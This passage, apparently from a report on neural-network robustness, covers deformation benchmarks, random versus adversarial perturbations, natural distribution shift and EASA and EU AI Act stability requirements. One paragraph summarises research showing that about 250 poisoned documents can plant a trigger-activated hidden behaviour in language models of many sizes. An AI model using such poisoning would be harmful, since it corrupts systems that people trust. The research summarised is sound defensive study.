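If similarity causes the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar deformations. The researchers therefore built 30 new deformations and chose the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary network the same. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50, with the improvement over ordinary training in the last two columns.

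| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new deformations | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new deformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a square patch) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (overlaid edited copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

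DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network with deliberately disturbed internals. Other researchers trained the network in the last row, using different settings.

Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage, while the broadest method kept more than half. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a varied training scheme is more likely to produce something similar to a new deformation. They also tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to larger datasets or better designs. These models' errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points on the new set, so the new deformations were not simply harder.

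The average still depends heavily on which deformations it includes. With two of the ten deformations removed, networks trained with AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 57.4%. One of the two removed scatters dark pixels over the image, which resembles impulse noise even though the two are very different by the distance measure.

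If a deformation was in the training data, a test with it measures how well the network has learned that deformation, and the same is largely true if the training data contained a similar one. The result is still useful to someone who expects exactly that kind of damage, such as the operator of a camera with a known fault, but it is weak evidence of stability under unfamiliar damage. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend treating deformations like data, with one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. The four extra deformations supplied with ImageNet-C can't serve as the final test set because they resemble the other 15.

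### Random changes and worst-case changes

Random noise usually does far less harm than an adversarial attack, which is a change of the same size chosen to cause an error. To see why, suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x + b for an image x with d numbers, and chooses between two categories by the sign of the score. Adding a change v of length r to the image moves the score by w·v.

The most damaging change points directly along w or against it and moves the score by r‖w‖. In a random direction, the squared components of v add up to r² and share this total equally on average, so the component along w has a typical size of r/√d. Therefore

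Worst-case movement / typical random movement = r‖w‖ / (r‖w‖/√d) = √d

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the worst-case change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of equal length. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 numbers, the ratio is about 55. Attackers often limit how much each pixel can change instead of the total length of the change. The ratio is then at most √d, a limit it reaches when all the weights in w are equally large.

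Real, nonlinear networks show the same contrast. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call it the "paradox of apparent stability". They split the ten CIFAR-10 categories into 45 pairs and trained a network to tell each pair apart, with an average test accuracy of about 94%. For each correctly labeled image, they calculated the direction in which the network's error rose fastest and looked for the smallest step in that direction that changed the network's answer. They found one for 70% to nearly 100% of the test images, depending on the pair.

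They then applied 2,000 random changes to every image they had attacked successfully. These changes were 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the successful attack on that image.

| Length compared with the attack | Share of attackable test images that any of the 2,000 changes flipped |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0 to 0.26% |
| 2 times | 0 to 1.47% |
| 5 times | 0.10 to 16.57% |
| 10 times | 4.73 to 58.79% |

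The ranges cover the 45 pairs of categories. Even the largest figures make random noise look more dangerous than it is, because one harmful change in 2,000 was enough to count. For one picture of a cat, an attack that altered no color value by more than 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed the answer to "aeroplane". Random changes ten times as long made the cat difficult to see, but only 83 in 2,000 changed the answer to "aeroplane".

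The linear calculation predicts even fewer flips than were observed. A random change ten times as long as the attack would cross the boundary between the categories only if it lay about 5.5 standard deviations from the average, which has a chance of roughly one in 66 million. The difference suggests that the boundaries were curved or that a shorter attack than the one the researchers found would have flipped many of the images.

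Sutton and colleagues also prove that accuracy, vulnerability and apparent stability can occur together. In their simplest model, each category's inputs are spread evenly through an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The centers of the two balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between them. Balls this close would overlap almost completely in two or three dimensions, but they share very little volume in high dimensions, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its center. Most points are therefore on the correct side of the boundary but only about ε away from it.

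With ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the formulas guarantee that the classifier mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million. A deliberately chosen change of length 0.1 can flip the label of all but about 2 points in a million, but a random change of up to that length causes an error in at most about 3 cases in 100,000. A tester who tried 1,000 random changes on each of 1,000 points would probably find a few dozen errors at most, even though almost every point was open to attack.

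The taxiing aircraft described earlier is a practical example. Deliberately chosen image changes drove it off the taxiway, but random changes with the same pixel limit did not.

### Training on noise does not remove attacks

Bishop's penalty reduces the slope, which also weakens the worst-case change, but only slightly. Noise of length r has a standard deviation of only r/√d per pixel, so the penalty is r²‖∇f(x)‖²/d. Training therefore does little to reduce the network's sensitivity in the direction an attacker would use, because random noise hardly ever points that way.

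Sutton and colleagues tested this by adding fresh random noise to every training image for nine of their pairs. At the strongest setting, the noise could change each color value by up to 1, the full range from black to white. Average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of correctly labeled images open to attack stayed at about 90%. The average length of a successful attack rose only from 0.91 to 1.01. The loss of accuracy may explain some of that rise, because images near the boundary are the easiest to attack and are no longer counted once a network mislabels them.

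Laugros and colleagues trained one network on ten common deformations and others on attacks, then tested all of them on both. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is an attack that takes several small steps, each chosen to raise the network's error. In this test, the attacker had full access to the network's weights. The numbers are robustness scores, where 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Network | Average of ten deformations | Gaussian noise | Blur | Lower contrast | PGD attack |
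|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the ten deformations | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Trained on PGD attacks | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Training on common deformations gave almost no protection against attacks, and training on attacks did not change average robustness to common deformations. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The first result supports this, but in the second, large gains and losses cancelled out. Training on attacks helped with noise and blur about as much as training on those deformations did, but made the network worse at handling low contrast, shifted images and changed brightness. The average would have risen if the set of deformations had included more kinds of noise and fewer changes of lighting.

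Other experiments give mixed results. Rusak and colleagues tested an attack-trained network on the full ImageNet-C and saw slight losses on JPEG and elastic deformations and severe losses on some others. Earlier researchers had found gains on JPEG and elastic deformations, but they used a 100-category subset. The network that Rusak and colleagues trained on noise became slightly more resistant to attacks. Laermann and colleagues found that stability training with Gaussian noise helped against a simple one-step attack, but they caution that resisting this attack is weak evidence of resisting stronger ones. Results under random noise, good or bad, don't reliably show how a network will respond to attacks, so a tester who cares about attackers has to run attacks.

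Random and chosen damage to training data also have different effects. In the experiments described earlier, networks tolerated large amounts of random labels and gibberish, but an attacker who writes the damaged examples can achieve much more with far fewer of them. In a 2025 paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a hidden behavior in language models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of poisoned text that an attacker needs can therefore shrink as training sets grow. A model poisoned this way behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input, so its accuracy on an ordinary test set may not fall. A tester who added random errors at the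 same tiny rate would also see no effect, and could wrongly conclude that the training procedure is safe at that rate.

### Artificial deformations and natural shift

Natural changes in data differ from both random noise and attacks. New photographs may come from other cameras, countries or decades, or show familiar objects from unusual angles. Even carefully repeating a collection procedure can shift the data. When Recht and colleagues followed the original ImageNet procedure to collect a new test set in 2019, existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it.

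Taori, Dave and colleagues asked in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) whether results on artificial deformations predict results on data that has changed naturally. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial noise, weather and attacks as well as newly collected photographs and video frames.

They took account of the fact that models with high accuracy on the standard test set usually do better on new photographs too. Write A₁ for a model's accuracy on the standard test set and A₂ for its accuracy on the shifted one. A curve β, fitted to ordinary models, predicts A₂ from A₁, and the difference is the model's effective robustness:

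Effective robustness = A₂ − β(A₁)

Suppose that ordinary models with 76% accuracy on the standard test usually reach 63% on the new photographs (these numbers are invented). A model that scores 76% on the standard test and 68% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. A model that scores 80% and 67% has none if ordinary models with 80% on the standard test also reach 67% on the new photographs, even though 67% is higher than the 63% typical of models with 76%.

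Taori and colleagues found that networks robust to artificial deformations were often little or no more robust to natural shifts. Most methods for making networks robust gave no effective robustness on the natural test sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases, though most of the accuracy loss remained.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They built several new test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabeled about 64% of them. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment reduced this to about 53%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same categories barely changed. Pre-training on roughly ten times as much labeled data reduced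 the error by only about one percentage point.

Better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain this gain, so the gain would also count as effective robustness. The same kinds of training helped when textures and fine image details changed, but not when photographs of storefronts came from a different country.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different natural test sets. Artificial deformations should predict natural changes that look similar to them and fail to predict others. A painting changes an object's textures, as do many of the edits in AugMix and DeepAugment. A new camera angle or a foreign style of shop front changes the objects and their arrangement, which noise, blur and compression leave intact. Mintun and colleagues did not measure the similarity for either study's natural test sets, so this explanation is plausible but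 untested. It does suggest checking a proposed deformation against a sample of the natural changes that a system will meet.

### Tests that have become familiar

Tests of natural shifts are harder to interpret for models trained on huge collections of web images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. One version of CLIP and an older ImageNet network both labeled 76.2% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly, but on the ImageNet-R pictures CLIP scored 88.9% and the older network 37.7%. This agrees with the earlier finding that varied data helps with natural shifts. However, the web is full of paintings and cartoons like those in ImageNet-R, so the test may not have been a shift for CLIP.

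Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues examined this in a 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted images from LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images, into natural photographs and renditions, then trained CLIP models on only one kind. Models trained without renditions did much worse on them, so a large part of the apparent robustness came from training on similar pictures.

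The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C. Web images already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, and Li, Klein and colleagues argued in 2025 that most ImageNet-C deformations are now familiar to models trained on such images. A high score could mean that a model copes well with new kinds of damage or only that it has seen these kinds before. Their benchmark, *LAION-C*, therefore uses six deformations that should be rare even on the web, such as covering the picture with stickers or overlaying a checkerboard of different brightness levels.

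These deformations were difficult for current models, including the multimodal systems GPT-4o and Gemini. But when the researchers tested people in a laboratory, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that people were more robust than networks on nearly all of their deformations, except when the network had been trained on the exact deformation in the test. Familiarity with ImageNet-C therefore doesn't explain all the progress since then. The new deformations will become less informative too if developers add them, or similar ones, to their training data.

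The 2026 results from VLM-RobustBench fit this explanation only partly. Strong JPEG compression, which is common on the web, did little harm to the Qwen and InternVL models. But resampling did the most harm, and resized pictures are also common on the web. The benchmark's resampling may have been unusually strong, or the models' patch-based design may make them sensitive to resampling regardless of what they saw in training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to search the training data for similar damage, but the developers of most leading models do not publish their data.

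## Stability requirements in aviation and regulation

Regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, even though researchers still disagree about how far deformation results generalize. In aviation, for example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024, which lists the evidence it expects to require before approving a system. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with people under their oversight. It excludes systems that keep learning at run time.

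### What applicants should show

EASA has separate objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the stability of the trained model. These correspond to the accuracy lost when training data is deformed and the accuracy lost when run-time inputs are deformed. Several objectives refer to the operational design domain, the range of conditions (such as light, weather and altitude) in which the system has to work.

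| Objective | What the applicant should do | Changes that EASA mentions |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Define measures of stability and robustness, with acceptable levels | Strength should be representative of the operational design domain |
| LM-11 | Analyze the stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced data points, added noise, labeling errors |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across the whole domain | Expected changes in the input, such as sensor noise |
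| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Snow, fog, inputs from outside the domain, adversarial cases |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Repeat the stability and robustness checks on the model in its final form for the target hardware | Sensor noise, snow, fog, inputs from outside the domain |

EASA's wording is weaker for training than for run time. Under LM-11, the applicant "should provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms," while under LM-12, the applicant should "perform and document the verification" of the trained model's stability. EASA does not specify what share of labels to change, how often to retrain or how much accuracy a model may lose. Applicants set and document the acceptable levels themselves.

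EASA also lists random starting weights, the optimization method and the choice of settings as possible sources of instability. A sensible analysis would therefore compare repeated training runs on clean and deformed data. This is difficult for a company that buys a finished model, because it may have neither the training data nor the code. EASA lets the buyer rely on the supplier's documentation for objective LM-11, but the objective applies in full if that documentation is insufficient.

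Before finishing, the applicant should confirm that the performance tests covered all pairs of operating parameters. Suppose there are five parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, with four settings each. Testing every combination would take 4⁵ = 1,024 conditions, but 16 well-chosen ones can cover every pair of settings. Those 16 can still miss a failure that occurs only when three settings combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens.

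### From guidance to proposed rules

The *Concept Paper* is non-binding guidance. EASA followed it on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It keeps much of the *Concept Paper*'s scope. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the NPA covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with or without labels.

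The main change is legal. The NPA would create one general framework for all areas of aviation, and a second proposal would connect it to the existing rules for each area. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the assurance requirements would depend on how much authority the AI has and how much it affects safety. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still lists robustness testing among the evidence for AI assurance and suggests asking whether that evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

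The proposal was not yet final in September 2026, so the stability requirements could still change. The public comment period had closed in March, but EASA still had to respond to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper*, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

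### What MLEAP found

EASA's objectives leave open which methods an applicant should use. The agency therefore initiated a two-year research project, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Their final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), examines three uses of AI:

- A speech recognition system transcribes air traffic control instructions. The target is a word error rate of 10%, whatever the background noise, accent or speed of speech.
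- A vision system looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- A neural network reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The target is a complete match.

The consortium compared three families of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on many test inputs. Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a network has some property. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgment of the outputs. This table gives some of the consortium's ratings of the methods, which are judgments, not measurements.

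| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistical methods |
| Which states the system can reach over time | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

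Only statistical methods, such as retraining the network and comparing the results, are suitable for checking the stability of the learning algorithm, because training is probably too large a computation for a formal proof.

One of the formal methods, abstract interpretation, passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the ranges at the last layer guarantee that the correct category always scores highest, no input change within the stated limits can alter the answer.

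The calculated ranges can be too wide, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is unstable. For example, if a and b are copies of the same number between 0 and 1, a − b is always 0, but treating them separately gives a range from −1 to 1. More precise descriptions of the possible values reduce this problem but take more computing.

The consortium judged most formal tools to be academic, with only a few industrial products emerging, and found that few could handle large networks. Most proofs are also local, covering only small changes around one input. Statistical methods have more mature software, but few tools help assemble suitable test data.

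Mathematical limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data were precise for medium-sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. EASA asks for such limits in another objective, so applicants with large networks will probably need other evidence.

The MLEAP Consortium concluded that EASA's stability and robustness requirements are workable, and it recommended combining different methods. For example, a tester could draw images at random from the operating conditions, use a formal tool to try to prove that the network is stable around each one, and then estimate statistically how often the proof fails.

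### From a test curve to a decision

Before a curve of accuracy against severity can be used to decide whether a system should pass, the applicant has to define the operating conditions, choose deformations that occur in them, and set an allowed loss of accuracy and a sample size. Suppose a camera system recognizes runways. Its sensor noise has a measured standard deviation of up to 0.04 in its operating conditions, and the safety assessment allows accuracy to fall by 1 percentage point.

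| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented) | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 90.2% |

The steep fall at 0.08 matters only if a faulty camera could produce that much noise. At 0.04 the loss is 0.9 points, so the system appears to pass, but that figure is only an estimate. Suppose the test used 3,000 images, of which 1.3% changed from right to wrong and 0.4% from wrong to right. The standard error is then about 0.24 points, and the 95% upper limit on the loss is 0.9 + 1.645 × 0.24, or about 1.3 points. If the true loss is 0.9, it would take about 46,000 images to bring that limit down to 1 point.

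Rare but dangerous failures, such as mistaking a road for a runway, need a separate calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 3/n rule mentioned earlier:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the applicant can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the test plan allows one failure, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n for n trials, so the same claim takes about 4,700 trials.

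The system has a good chance of passing only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. At a rate of 1 in 3,000, it would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time, compared with 90% at a rate of 1 in 30,000.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty deformed copies of each of 100 photographs are not 3,000 independent trials, and neither are 3,000 video frames from one landing. If the developer retrains after a failure and repeats the test on the same images, the calculation no longer holds, because the developer has used those images to improve the system. EASA likewise warns that a developer who revises a model after testing may need a new, independent test set.

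The result applies only to the deformations sampled, in the proportions sampled. If the 3,000 trials cover ten conditions equally, each condition gets only 300, so the limit for any one condition is about 1 in 100. Trials with sensor noise provide no evidence about fog, and trials with artificial fog may be a poor guide to real fog, given the mixed evidence on natural shift.

### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

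Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets a more general requirement that high-risk AI systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one accepted way to achieve this. The article also requires measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, where appropriate. It doesn't set a maximum loss of accuracy or a minimum number of tests.

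According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems have moved. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07.

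ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is more specific about methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. A draft of Part 3 defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input." Testers still have to measure accuracy separately, as with other checks for unchanged answers.

The MLEAP Consortium explains that EASA uses "stability" mainly for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, whereas ISO/IEC tends to call both "robustness". An applicant who uses both frameworks therefore has to check which meaning of "robustness" applies.

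### Lohn's objection

All these tests depend on a boundary between conditions in which a system should work and conditions in which it might not. People often call AI brittle, meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks down outside them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that a system might also fail within those limits or work outside them.

Lohn compared AI error rates with industrial safety levels to show that AI may not be reliable enough even within its limits. Aviation safety levels range from about one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 mislabeled more than 10% of photographs. A system that processes ten images per second handles 36,000 per hour. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, it would have to be about 99.999997% accurate to reach even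 the lowest of these levels.

By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion hours, it would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years.

Lohn examined what happens outside the limits by applying ten deformations at ten strengths to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and testing five networks on them. Accuracy often fell gradually as the deformations grew stronger, though the shape of the curve varied. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same share of the image. He concludes that testers should measure performance outside the design conditions instead of assuming that the system fails there.

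A curve averaged over many photographs can hide sudden failures. If each photograph abruptly becomes unrecognizable at a different noise level, the average still falls smoothly. In the taxiing experiment by Julian and colleagues, raising the limit on pixel changes very slightly was enough for the search to find changes that sent the aircraft off the taxiway.

Lohn suggests grading conditions by their distance from the training data and setting an acceptable failure rate for each grade. An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose 98% of inputs are familiar and fail 1 in 10,000 times. Another 1.9% are slightly unfamiliar and fail 1 in 1,000 times, and the last 0.1% are very unfamiliar and fail 1 in 10 times. The overall failure rate is about 2.2 in 10,000, and the very unfamiliar inputs cause almost half of the failures. Estimating how often such inputs occur is the hard part.

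A regulator can reply that safety targets apply to the whole system, not to each component, as Lohn himself acknowledges. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses if their failures were independent. But if 5% of one sensor's failures have a cause, such as fog, that also disables the other, they would fail together at least 50 times as often. Deformation tests can help if the tester applies the same fog to both sensors and counts joint failures.

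The regulator can also restrict where the system operates, require monitoring, and require a person to take over when conditions become unfamiliar. These measures reduce the risk without requiring the network to be reliable everywhere. They work only if the system detects the change in time and the person is ready to act, and EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. Handing over control may not be possible in Level 3 operations with nobody present, so the applicant would need stronger evidence of how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions or a safe way for it to stop.
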